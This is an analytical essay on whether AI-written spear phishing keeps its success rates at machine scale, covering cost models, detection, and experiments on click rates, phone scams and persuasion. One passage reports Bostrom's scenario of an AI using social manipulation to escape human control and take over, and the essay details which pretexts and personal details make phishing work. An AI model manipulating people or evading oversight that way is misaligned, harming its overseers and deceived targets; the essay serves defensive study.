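# Whether social engineering success rates hold up at machine scale

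## The argument that volume overwhelms human defences

Social engineering means deceiving someone into giving access, information or money. The attacker always uses a pretext, which is a false identity or story, such as claiming to call from the bank or to be organising a conference. Phishing is social engineering by message, in which the attacker seeks a click, a password, a payment or a reply. In generic phishing everyone gets the same text, while in spear phishing the attacker tailors each message to its recipient, which requires some knowledge of that person's work, interests or acquaintances.

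Until recently, a person had to tailor each deceptive message to its target. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do this for a few cents a message, so one attacker could in principle send a different deception to each of several million people. But success rates from experiments on a few thousand people may not hold at a thousand times the volume, because email filters, phone networks and banks' fraud systems are designed partly to detect high volume.

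The argument for expecting the attacker to win starts from the premise that a tailored deception fools more people than a generic one. Tailoring used to need a skilled person for each target, so an attacker could make many poor attempts or a few good ones. AI can do the tailoring without that person, so the attacker can now make as many good attempts as poor ones before. Because nobody's judgement is perfect, enough attempts will always fool someone.

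### Who makes the argument

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made this argument early and in full in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a forecast by 26 authors from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere. They described a trade-off between the scale of attacks and their effectiveness. Generic phishing is profitable despite very low success rates because it reaches so many people. Spear phishing works more often, but its most advanced forms need skilled labour to choose worthwhile targets, research their social and professional networks, and write something plausible in that context. If software can do part of the research and writing, the trade-off becomes "less acute". They expected more people to become capable of spear phishing, possibly including attackers who don't speak their targets' language. They also expected "mass spear phishing", in which attackers become less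 selective about their targets.

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. Their closest evidence was a demonstration by researchers at the security firm ZeroFox, whose automated system wrote tweets to match each user's interests and drew a high rate of clicks. They also cited Russian hackers who had sent tailored messages carrying malware to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. That operation probably took a lot of human time, and automation could have extended it.

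Experiments have since supported the claim about labour. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants among four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for human experts' messages, 54% for fully automated messages, and 56% for messages from an AI with a human in the loop. The groups averaged about 25 people, so the match between human and automated results is only approximate. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, found click rates of 3.9% for generic messages and 10.0% for automated personalised ones among about 7,700 university employees.

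The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the idea much further in his book *Superintelligence*. He lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter. The AI would use it to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that met this condition would outclass the defenders by definition, so the scenario is little help in judging an attacker whose messages are only as good as a competent human's. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to an assumption underlying the chapter, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. His objection also applies on the smaller scale of phishing,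 where a spam filter can still catch a far more persuasive message.

Another version of the argument relies on reach. The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that AI companies can address almost one billion people through their own chat interfaces. A company can reach these users directly, whereas a phisher must get messages through email providers or phone networks that others run and monitor.

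### Scalable and non-scalable attacks

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, supplied the vocabulary for asking how an attacker's costs grow. An attack is scalable, according to Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the total cost:

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

Here C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. All other attacks are non-scalable, and their cost is proportional to the number of targets, C(N) ∝ N. (Brundage and colleagues use "scalable" differently, for an AI system that can do a task many more times if it gets more computing power. Herley's definition concerns cost.)

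Viruses, worms and phishing by spam are scalable under this definition. Herley classed spear phishing as not scalable, along with anything that "can't be completely automated, or involves per-target effort". The Nigerian advance-fee fraud is only partly scalable, because it opens with a mass mailing but then somebody has to work on each person who answers.

The classification largely explained why most people never face a targeted attacker. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley reasoned that an attacker who spends effort on each target reaches far fewer people than a spammer does, and has to compensate by choosing targets of above-average value, who are rare. On the paper's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, because the very rich pull up the average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives another example. Knowing the name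 of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

AI reopens the question because it automates this kind of look-up. A program can search the web for each address, summarise what it finds and write a message, using only seconds of computing per target.

Each message still adds a little to the cost. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) puts the time needed to build such a system at roughly 260 hours, and Czybik and colleagues estimated a running cost of just under $0.03 per message. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the system costs $13,000 before it sends anything. Going from 10,000 messages to 20,000 then raises the total from $13,300 to $13,600, which easily satisfies Herley's inequality, but going from 10 million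 to 20 million raises it from $313,000 to $613,000, which does not. On these assumptions, AI spear phishing is scalable up to perhaps a hundred thousand messages, after which the total cost gradually becomes proportional to the number sent. Even then, each message costs very little. The human author in the same experiment had seven minutes per message, which comes to nearly $6 at the assumed wage, almost 200 times the machine's cost.

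Messages are also only part of an attacker's costs. Herley's C includes the cost of finding people who will succumb and of turning access into money, and cheap messages do not by themselves reduce either. Herley argues that if attacks cost nothing, spam should overwhelm all other traffic, and the puzzle would be why there is so little of it.

Herley's more serious counterpoint is that an attack on millions of people is hard to miss. Defenders put more effort into stopping it, and other criminals copy the technique and compete for the same victims. A single carefully researched message to a finance director leaves very little for anyone to find, but a million such messages would be as noticeable as spam. Herley therefore looked among non-scalable attacks for ones that most people could safely neglect, and held that everyone must defend against scalable attacks. If AI makes spear phishing scalable,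 attackers will save labour but become much easier to notice.

Defenders exploit this visibility through aggregate countermeasures, which pool signals from many targets so that attempts on some help protect the others. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of Google's spam filter, which improves because Google has so many users' data to train it on. But they also argued that an attacker who works at large scale can use AI to vary the details for each target, and can collect data on what works and adjust tactics. They wrote that this "may outweigh" defenders' ability to learn to recognise an attack's signature.

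Volume may overwhelm human defences, but much depends on how well defenders can link a million differently worded messages to one campaign, meaning a set of attempts that share an operator, infrastructure or aim. Tailoring the messages does not in itself change the servers, sender domains, phone numbers or receiving bank accounts, and an attacker who wants fresh ones for every target must again pay for each target. The attacker also needs a large number of attempts to learn what works, and defenders can learn from the same attempts.

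### Four factors and the value of one more attempt

A single formula holds both sides of this dispute:

successes = N × delivery rate × deception rate × payoff rate

N is the number of attempts. The delivery rate is the share of attempts that reach a person's inbox or phone. The deception rate is the share of people reached who do what the attacker asks, although studies often measure only clicks. The payoff rate is the share of successful deceptions that give the attacker usable access or money he can keep.

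The argument from cheap labour is about raising N while holding the deception rate near what a human spear phisher achieves. Bostrom's scenario is mainly about raising the deception rate. Neither gives a reason to expect delivery or payoff to hold steady, and because the factors multiply, a loss in one can cancel a gain in another. Raising the deception rate from 3.9% to 10% multiplies successes by about 2.6, but a fall in the delivery rate from 90% to 35% would cancel that gain.

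If all the rates stayed constant, successes would grow in step with N and the argument from volume would be right. Each rate may fall as N grows, however. Write r(N) for the product of the three rates at volume N. The attacker then has N · r(N) successes, and one more attempt changes the total by approximately

r(N) + N · r′(N)

where r′(N) is the change in the overall rate per extra attempt. The term r(N) is the chance that the extra attempt itself succeeds. The term N · r′(N) is zero or negative when the rates do not rise with volume, and it measures the damage that the extra attempt does to all the others by making the campaign easier to detect.

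Suppose an attacker sends a million messages and succeeds 100 times, a rate of 1 in 10,000. He then sends another 10,000 messages, 1% more, and the extra attention they draw lowers his overall success rate by 1%. He now has 99.99 successes, so the additional messages have gained him nothing.

More generally, suppose the overall success rate falls in proportion to N^(−a) as volume N grows, so that the number of successes grows as N^(1−a). If a = 0, a hundredfold increase in volume brings a hundred times as many successes. If a = 0.5, it brings ten times as many. If a = 1, it brings no increase, and if a is greater than 1, the larger campaign has fewer successes than the smaller one. Real rates may not follow such a smooth curve, since they can drop abruptly when a provider blocks a whole campaign.

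A sensible attacker stops before the total starts to fall. Scaling no longer helps him once the gain from another attempt is too small to justify the expense or the risk. The expense limits him little at these prices. If a success is worth $1,000, three-cent messages pay for themselves as long as they add more than about one success per 33,000 sent. The risk is harder to estimate, because an attempt that gains little may still expose a server, an account or an identity that he needs for other attempts.

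### When one success is enough

The argument from volume is most striking when an attacker wants to get into one organisation's network. A thief who collects from many victims cares about the total number of successes, but this attacker may need only one. Czybik and colleagues note that "a single compromise is often sufficient to infiltrate an IT infrastructure". BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of them work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to contain the damage.

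Let p be the probability that one message gets a click. The chance that n recipients all refrain from clicking is (1 − p)^n, provided that their decisions are independent, so the chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 99% chance of at least one click, the attacker needs to send at least ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) messages, where p is the click rate. This is roughly 4.6/p when p is small. The attacker needs 116 messages at the generic click rate of 3.9% and 44 at the personalised rate of 10%.

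| Messages sent | Chance of at least one click at 3.9% | Chance of at least one click at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 32.8% | 65.1% |
| 20 | 54.9% | 87.8% |
| 44 | 82.6% | 99.0% |
| 116 | 99.0% | over 99.99% |
| 200 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

These numbers are alarming for anyone who runs a network, but they are weak evidence that machine scale matters. In a company of 1,000 people, the first 116 generic messages give the attacker a 99% chance of at least one success, so the other 884 can add at most one percentage point. Personalisation reduces the 116 messages to 44, which saves about two dollars at three cents each, though being less visible probably matters more to the attacker than the money. The old labour limit did not protect a single organisation very well either, since a person who spends seven minutes on each message can write 44 in a little over five hours.

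AI lets an attacker do this to many organisations at once. Forty-four messages to each of 1,000 companies is 44,000 messages, which would cost about $1,300. On the same assumptions, about 990 of the companies would have at least one employee who clicked. Volume becomes useful to the attacker again at this scale, but detection also becomes useful to defenders again, because companies that share an email provider or security vendor can also share its blocks.

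These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that recipients click independently. Differences between individuals have little effect on the formula's accuracy, and for a given average click rate they make at least one click slightly more likely. Causes that affect many messages at once can make the formula inaccurate. If there is a 20% chance that a filter stops every message in the campaign, the chance of a click cannot exceed 80%, whether the attacker sends 100 messages or 10,000. A report from an alert employee can have a similar effect. If security staff remove the remaining messages after 20 people have read theirs, n is 20 however many the attacker sent, and the chance of at least one click is 55% with generic text and 88% with personalised text.

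An attacker also needs more than a click to get in. The 3.9% and 10% come from an experiment that counted only clicks, and the university exempted the messages from its spam filter. For a real attack, p has to be the product of the delivery, deception and payoff rates. If every message arrived and one click in ten gave usable access (an assumed rate), the attacker would need 459 personalised messages instead of 44 for a 99% chance of getting in, or 1,179 generic ones instead of 116. A machine can write that many in about a day, but most organisations do not have 1,179 people to send them to.

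## How often people fall for automated personalised messages

The click rates of 3.9% and 10% come from Czybik and colleagues' field experiment at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, the best evidence so far on how often automated spear phishing works on people doing their ordinary jobs. The 10% figure holds up well, but the gain over generic phishing looks much smaller when comparing similar people.

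### The university experiment

The experiment covered 7,741 employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. Czybik and colleagues searched the web for each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 of them. For most of these people, small open-source language models picked out facts from the first five search results, condensed them into a profile, chose a fitting sender from a list of invented ones and wrote the email. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so an attacker in 2026 can easily get better ones. Most of the emails were about conferences, seminars, research collaborations or administrative matters.

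Of the people in the study, 3,310 got one of these AI spear-phishing emails. Another 100 each got an email that a senior security researcher wrote by hand after reading about them online for five minutes. The remaining 4,331 got generic phishing emails. Half of these were password-reset messages written by a person, and half were staff survey invitations written by GPT-4o, a commercial model made by OpenAI.

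Because the university insisted on a briefing, all employees received a message a week before the first emails went out. It announced phishing training and told them to delete anything suspicious without clicking. Employees who clicked anyway saw a page explaining the exercise.

Of the people whom the emails reached, 10.4% clicked on the AI spear phishing, 24.2% on the hand-written spear phishing, 3.7% on the generic AI message and 4.1% on the generic human one. (The 10.0% that Czybik and colleagues report for AI spear phishing is 330 clicks out of 3,310 emails sent. Only 3,177 arrived, which makes it 10.4%. Their other three headline rates already use delivered emails.)

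### Whether personalising almost triples the clicks

In their abstract, Czybik and colleagues write that AI spear phishing "almost triples the click rate compared to generic phishing strategies". Elsewhere they give a factor of 2.74, which is the 10.8% click rate for spear phishing divided by the 3.9% rate for generic phishing. The 10.8% includes the 24 clicks on hand-written emails, and the factor for the AI emails alone is 2.6.

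A larger problem with the comparison is that the search found nothing about 3,731 people, so they could only be sent generic phishing emails. They made up 85% of the people who got those emails. If they are less likely to click than their colleagues, the factor of 2.6 reflects that difference as well as the effect of personalising.

People without public information do seem less likely to click. Czybik and colleagues also randomly picked 600 people with public information and sent them generic messages. Of those who received one, 5.9% clicked, against 3.6% of the people without public information. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap that large would arise by chance a little more than one time in a hundred. Some of the addresses that don't appear online may belong to people who hardly use them, though the experiment can't confirm that.

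The random 600 make a fair comparison possible. The table gives clicks out of delivered emails, from the detailed breakdown in the paper's appendix.

| Public information about the recipient | AI spear phishing | Generic, AI-written | Generic, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short profile | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 7 of 92 (7.6%) | 3 of 91 (3.3%) |
| Medium profile | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 6 of 83 (7.2%) | 6 of 98 (6.1%) |
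| Long profile | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 5 of 89 (5.6%) | 5 of 94 (5.3%) |
| Everyone with a profile | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |
| Nothing found | none sent | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

(For everyone with a profile, the appendix prints 10.0%, 6.0% and 4.7%, which are again shares of emails sent.)

Among people with a profile, AI spear phishing had a click rate 1.5 times that of the generic AI message and 2.1 times that of the human-written one. Its click rate was 1.8 times that of the two generic messages combined, but they drew only 32 clicks, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.25 to 2.5. The difference from the generic AI message alone narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

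So AI spear phishing very probably beat generic phishing at this university, by a factor closer to two than to three. A fall in the delivery rate from 90% to about 51% would then cancel the attacker's gain, and the rate would not have to fall to 35%.

Even the 1.8 figure doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the pretexts also differed. A conference invitation may tempt academics more than a password reset does. Click rates for generic messages also vary. In 2024, two password messages in the same university's training programme drew clicks from 5.3% of scientific staff and 7.0% of other staff.

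### Why the richest profiles gave the lowest rates

People with long profiles clicked on AI spear phishing half as often as the others, even though their profiles offered more information to use in deceiving them. They clicked on it hardly more often than on generic messages (6.3% against 5.5%).

Czybik and colleagues looked for the cause in the text of the emails. When the models had little material, they tended to copy it, so the emails stayed close to the few facts available. With more material, they paraphrased, and the emails reflected the person less closely. About 70% of the emails to people with long profiles shared almost no frequent words with the profile, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones. The share of a profile's words that appeared in the email was practically the same for all three groups (a median of 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others).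 These differences seem too small to have halved the click rate on their own.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) found a similar dilution in emails that models wrote from people's Instagram posts. Each user's posts yielded eight or nine named people, places, organisations and similar details. The emails contained between 17 and 50, most of them invented, and only one or two came from the user's own posts. People in a user study still found these emails less suspicious than real phishing messages. The researchers never sent the emails to the targets, so there is no click rate.

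Accuracy probably matters more than quantity. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers for details of their jobs and had GPT-4o use them to write phishing emails. The workers knew the emails were simulated. They said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when the email named only their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when it also included their name, job title and duties, a colleague and a shared project. The extra detail helped, but the workers had supplied it themselves. People noticed when the model still got something wrong. One participant objected to a mention of lesson plans, which the job didn't involve. A program that gathers facts from the web has nobody to correct it, and the Braunschweig models sometimes combined details about people with similar names.

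People with long profiles may also have been different to begin with. A professor who appears often on the university's website presumably gets plenty of conference invitations, both genuine and dubious, and may have learnt to ignore them. Their ordinary click rate on generic messages doesn't rule this out, since those messages were about passwords and surveys. Czybik and colleagues could not assign profile lengths at random, so their data don't separate these explanations.

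### Why 54% and 10% can both be right

Heiding and colleagues got a 54% click rate with fully automated emails, about five times the Braunschweig figure, but the two experiments differed in nearly everything that affects whether people click.

Their participants were students and other people around universities, recruited through flyers and emails offering a $5 gift card. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, participants gave their affiliation and field of work when they signed up, and the researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They were therefore expecting messages suited to their interests, whereas the employees in Braunschweig were expecting a phishing test. Their answers also helped the program find the right person online, and it found accurate and useful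 information in 88% of cases. The program wrote the emails with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model much more capable than the small ones used in Braunschweig.

The 54% for human experts also needs careful interpretation, because everyone in that group got the same invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, worded to suit a student of any subject. This generic phishing email, sent to a well-chosen group, did just as well as AI emails built from each person's own profile. The researchers doubted that it would work on a larger and more varied audience. The experiment gives no sign that tailoring emails to the individual added anything for this audience, but the groups were small enough that a sizeable benefit could have gone undetected.

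In raw numbers, 14 of 26 people clicked in the automated emails, 13 of 24 in the expert's email and 3 of 26 in the control message. The 95% interval for the automated emails' click rate runs from about 35% to 71%. The control message was a weak baseline because it was spam that the researchers had toned down until ordinary email programs accepted it.

Industry reports often cite click rates of 54% for AI phishing and 12% for ordinary phishing. Those figures match this experiment, in which 14 people clicked on the AI phishing and 3 on the ordinary phishing, all of them volunteers who had agreed to receive marketing emails. The 10% from Braunschweig is a better guide for a workplace, though other workplaces could differ a lot. Czybik and colleagues list an earlier trial in which AI-written emails without any personalisation drew click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies.

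### Older people, phone calls and long conversations

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. It reports that the emails "compromised" 11% of participants, meaning that 12 people clicked a link. Each volunteer got between one and three emails, 268 in all, so the rate per email was about 4.5%. This is close to the rate for generic messages in Braunschweig, which makes sense because these emails were templates too. One offered free coffee at a charity event and had little more than a space for the recipient's name. The per-person and per-email rates are consistent, since a 4.5% chance per email over an average of 2.5 emails gives about an 11% chance of clicking at least once.

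The trial had no younger group and no human-written emails, so it can't show whether age or AI made any difference. Heiding and Lermen suspect their rate is too low, because people who join a study about email and then get several odd messages within a few days may become careful.

Phone calls produced much higher rates, though the people called were in a much less natural position. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system that conducts phone conversations by itself ("vishing" is phishing by voice). It spoke to 240 paid participants, who played employees of a fictitious company with access to some sensitive information, and 52% of them disclosed sensitive information. The researchers had divided the participants into four groups with increasingly explicit warnings. The rate fell from 77% among those given no warning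 to 33% among those given the strongest.

The participants were paid to take the call and lost nothing by talking, because the secrets were invented. Most people would be more guarded with an unknown caller, and Figueiredo and colleagues caution that the results don't carry over directly to the real world. A warning cut the share of people deceived by the AI caller from 77% to 33%. That drop is probably more informative than either figure, since both groups were in the same artificial situation.

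Some frauds take weeks of conversation. In romance-baiting, the scammer builds an intimate relationship before money comes up. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 22 participants exchanged messages with a human and an AI, having been told that both were people. When the partners eventually made a request, 46% of participants (about ten people) did what the AI asked and 18% (four people) did what the human asked. Participants also trusted the AI more on standard questionnaires. With a sample of 22, the size of the AI's advantage is very uncertain, but any advantage is notable because real operations fill whole compounds with people to do this work.

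### From a click to a compromise

All the email trials counted clicks or something weaker, and people can click without believing the message. In Braunschweig, 19 of the 330 people who clicked on AI spear phishing answered a question about whether they had suspected that something was wrong, and on average they leaned towards agreeing that they had. Of the motives listed, they endorsed curiosity most. So few answers can't support much, but click counts don't distinguish an employee who believes the message from one who knows that a phishing test is coming and wants to see what is behind the link.

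Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many phishing clicks lead to payment, so they calculated phishing profits using conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which have a median of 2.35% and range from 0.6% to 7.9% between industries. At those rates, the 104 clicks expected from 1,000 AI spear-phishing emails delivered in Braunschweig would produce between 0.6 and 8 paying victims. The estimated number of victims per click therefore varies thirteenfold, whereas AI spear phishing changed the number of clicks less than twofold. The true rate for phishing could also be above or below this range. One of the older Californians who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, said in an interview that a real scam had recently fooled him and that he would have lost money if his bank had not declined the transaction.

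All of these trials also measured only people who had received the message, usually because someone had arranged for it to get through. The university let the sending server past its spam filter, the phone participants had signed up for a call, and the romance participants had agreed to chat. The results are therefore deception rates among people reached, and a real campaign would also lose some messages before delivery.

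### Whether better models will raise the rates

The hand-written emails in Braunschweig suggest that automated ones could do better. The person who wrote them used the same kind of web search and the same invented senders as the program, but got clicks from 24 of 99 people, 2.3 times the program's rate of 10.4%. With so few people, the true rate for the hand-written emails could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the program's rate. So the small models made poor use of the information they had. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles than their own models did.

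They treat the hand-written result as an upper bound on what better models might achieve, which is doubtful because it reflects only what a person can do in seven minutes per email. Heiding and colleagues saw fast progress in a single year. In an earlier trial, summarised by Czybik and colleagues, AI-written emails reached click rates of up to 44%, and the best human-written ones reached 79%. By the 2024 experiment, AI and human click rates were level. Over the same period, the share of AI emails that the researchers saw no need to correct rose from 25% to 71%. The participants and emails also changed, so only the direction of this trend is reliable.

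In open persuasion, AI already outperforms experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and several leading models. In the first, people rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and stood to win cash prizes, shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Debaters who then spent another eight hours studying and practising against the AI still trailed it by 4.1 points.

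In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over a control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Much of that difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers. That share is the more relevant measure for phishing, since a recipient either clicks or doesn't.

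The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

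A phishing email is one short message, so most of this advantage doesn't apply to it. Better models will probably get closer to the hand-written rate by choosing the right facts and a fitting pretext, which is a different skill from outarguing someone. The persuasion results apply more directly to frauds that run through a long chat, such as romance-baiting. But the participants were paid volunteers who typically stayed in the conversation for ten minutes or more, whereas a stranger's first message has to get the recipient's attention before any argument can begin. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, for influence in general, the number of people a message reaches tends to vary far more than how persuasive it is.

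Better information might raise success rates more than better writing would. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite earlier research in which using people's social connections raised phishing success from 16% to 72%. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, emails that mentioned a real colleague got the highest share of stated clicks, 47.3%, against 31.0% for emails that seemed to come from a department. A rate of 10.4% can rise at most about tenfold, to 100%, and matching the hand-written emails would only slightly more than double it.

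None of these researchers varied the number of messages people received, and the deception rate may depend on it. In Braunschweig, each employee got a single email. If tailored phishing arrived every week, people might learn to distrust it, as they may already have with password resets. The rate for the human-written reset message was 4.1%, down from 5.3% and 7.0% for similar messages in 2024. Czybik and colleagues think growing awareness may explain the fall, though they also mention holidays and inactive accounts. The warnings in the phone experiment reduced deception by much more.

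One result in the survey by Francia and colleagues favours the attacker, however. Among responses other than a click, the share in which people said they would report the email as phishing fell from 37% to 28% as the emails became more personal, while the share in which they said they would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people do the same with real emails, defenders would get fewer reports of a tailored campaign, even from the people it fails to fool.

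## What an attempt costs and who becomes worth attacking

An automated spear-phishing email costs three cents, excluding the cost of sending it. Czybik and colleagues produced 4,010 emails for roughly $120, of which $20 paid for web searches. The other $100 is what 50 hours on one graphics processor would cost at $2 an hour. Extracting facts from web pages and condensing them into profiles took nearly 30 of those hours, and writing the emails took 11. The researcher who wrote 100 emails by hand needed 11 hours and 40 minutes, so at that rate all 4,010 would have taken about 470 hours.

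How much labour this saves depends on how thorough the human would have been. The writer in Braunschweig had seven minutes per email, while Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes for each when they did their program's job by hand for four targets. The program did it for about four cents in model fees.

The hand-written emails in Braunschweig also got more clicks, so cost per click is a fairer comparison. At $50 an hour, each click cost about $24 with hand-written emails and 29 cents with automated ones. Hand-written emails therefore cost about 80 times as much per click, compared with almost 200 times as much per message.

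Tailoring is less cost-effective when compared with generic phishing. Among people with a profile, it raised the click rate from about 5.9% to 10.4%, so each additional click cost 66 cents. If sending costs one cent per email, as Heiding and colleagues estimate, each click costs 17 cents with generic emails and 39 cents with tailored ones. An attacker with unlimited people to reach would do better to send more generic emails. Tailoring is worth the extra cost when recipients are scarce, for instance when the attacker wants to get into one particular company.

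### The estimate of fifty times more profit

Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns. Their model gives the expected profit from one email as

profit = m · p · q − w · t − C

Here m is the money a victim yields, p the chance of a click, q the chance that a click leads to payment, w the attacker's hourly wage in other work, t the hours he spends on the email, and C the email's other costs. They set m at $136, from an industry estimate, and took q from legitimate online marketing. C is one cent for sending, plus four cents for the model if AI writes the email. The table gives their results when w is the global average wage of $2.25 an hour. The last column includes the cost of building the system, which they put at $16,120 (260 hours at $62 an hour).

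| Share of clicks that pay | Human expert, profit per hour | AI, profit per hour | Recipients needed for AI to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$1.40 | $21.10 | 45,860 |
| 2.35% | $1.20 | $98.00 | 9,878 |
| 7.9% | $9.40 | $341.90 | 2,832 |

At the highest conversion rate, AI earns 36 times as much per hour as the expert, and at the middle rate it earns about 80 times as much. The difference per email is small at the highest rate, where an AI email earns $5.70 and an expert's earns $4.69, a ratio of 1.2. The rest of the gain comes from speed, because in the model an AI email takes one minute and an expert's takes 30. The estimate of 50 therefore depends almost entirely on volume, and it holds only if the extra emails do as well as the first ones.

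The 30 minutes are also questionable. Everyone in the expert's group got the same text, so half an hour works out to 75 seconds for each of the 24 recipients. The expert would then earn about $80 an hour at the middle conversion rate, not far below the AI's $98. A larger, more varied audience would probably need several texts, which would take a human more time. For the control message, which was reworked spam, the paper allows 15 minutes per email, whereas a real spammer spends practically no time on each copy. This is largely why ordinary phishing loses money in most of the paper's scenarios.

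A mass phisher already sends at high volume, so AI helps him by improving the result per message. With the click rates and running costs from Braunschweig and a sending cost of one cent, tailoring multiplies his profit per delivered email by 1.2 to 1.7, depending on the conversion rate.

The model has no delivery rate and instead includes a sending cost of one cent per email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the earlier version of the paper, explains that figure. Marketers recommend sending no more than about 100 emails from one domain before spam filters react, and a new domain costs about $1. Heiding and colleagues thus assume that an attacker can buy constant delivery at a fixed price per email, whether he sends a thousand emails or ten million. Ten million would take 100,000 domains, and neither version of the paper tests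 whether filters would treat those as unrelated senders.

Messages are so cheap that delivery could fall a long way before the attacker lost money. At the Braunschweig click rate and four cents per email, and assuming the middle conversion rate, he covers his running costs if at least 12% of the emails arrive. At the lowest conversion rate, he needs 47%. A fall in delivery would shrink the fiftyfold gain long before it made phishing unprofitable. If sending thirty times as many emails divided the overall success rate by the square root of 30, the attacker would have only 5.5 times as many successes.

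The model also holds conversion and payoff constant, although a growing campaign has to move on to less promising people, and banks see more payments that resemble one another. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that large profits may last only until people adapt. They also say their profit estimates are probably too high because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

### Finding the few people who will pay

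That omitted time is central to the account of target selection by Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). He calls a person viable if an attack on them ends in profit. Being rich or gullible is not enough, since someone whose password the attacker steals but whose money he cannot irreversibly move is not viable. Each attempt on a viable person brings a net gain G, each attempt on anyone else loses its cost C, and d is the share of people who are viable. Attacking everyone pays only if

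d · G > (1 − d) · C

If 1% of people are viable targets, the gain from each victim has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt, and if 1 in 10,000 is viable, more than 9,999 times. At $20 per attempt, a cost Herley uses in one example, each victim in the second case would have to yield almost $200,000.

An attacker who can't expect such sums has to choose his targets. Even if he chooses well on average, a run of bad luck may use up his money. If a victim is worth 1,000 times the cost of a failure, an attacker using the most profitable strategy still has a 37% chance of finding no victim in 1,000 attempts, which cost him $20,000. If he starts with only $10,000, he has a 60% chance of running out of money before his first victim. Herley therefore expects attackers to be much more cautious than the long-run calculation suggests, and considers one who needs a victim for every 20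 failures.

Take a million people, of whom 100 are viable and 999,900 are not. The attacker looks for some trait that viable people are more likely to have. To get one victim for every 20 failures, he needs it to be more common among them by a factor of

(1 − d)/d × 1/20 = 9,999/20 ≈ 500

Suppose an attacker targets everyone who has a certain trait, in a population of 100 viable people and a million others. If half of the viable people have the trait, he gets 50 victims. Even if only one in 1,000 of the others has it, he also makes 1,000 failed attempts. If one in 100 had it, he would make 10,000 failed attempts for the same 50 victims, or 200 per victim.

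Traits that informative are hard to find because an attacker learns what distinguishes viable people mainly from his own past victims, and competitors have no reason to share what they have learned. Herley thinks an attacker might need hundreds of victims to develop a very accurate selection method. When victims are rare, an attacker has too few to develop the accuracy he needs to find more.

### Why an implausible story can pay

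Herley uses this problem to explain why so many advance-fee fraudsters tell a story that most people recognise as a scam. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. The fraudsters lie about everything else, so they could also claim to be in a different country, such as Portugal.

A fraudster loses the most on people who answer, believe him for weeks and then back out before paying. Herley argues that a ridiculous opening email deters these people, leaving the fraudster to correspond with the most credulous. A more sensible email would bring more replies and more victims, but less profit.

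Suppose a plausible email brings 1,000 replies and 20 payments of $2,000, while an implausible one brings 50 replies and 10 payments of the same size. If each conversation costs $50 in labour, the plausible email loses $10,000 and the implausible one earns $17,500.

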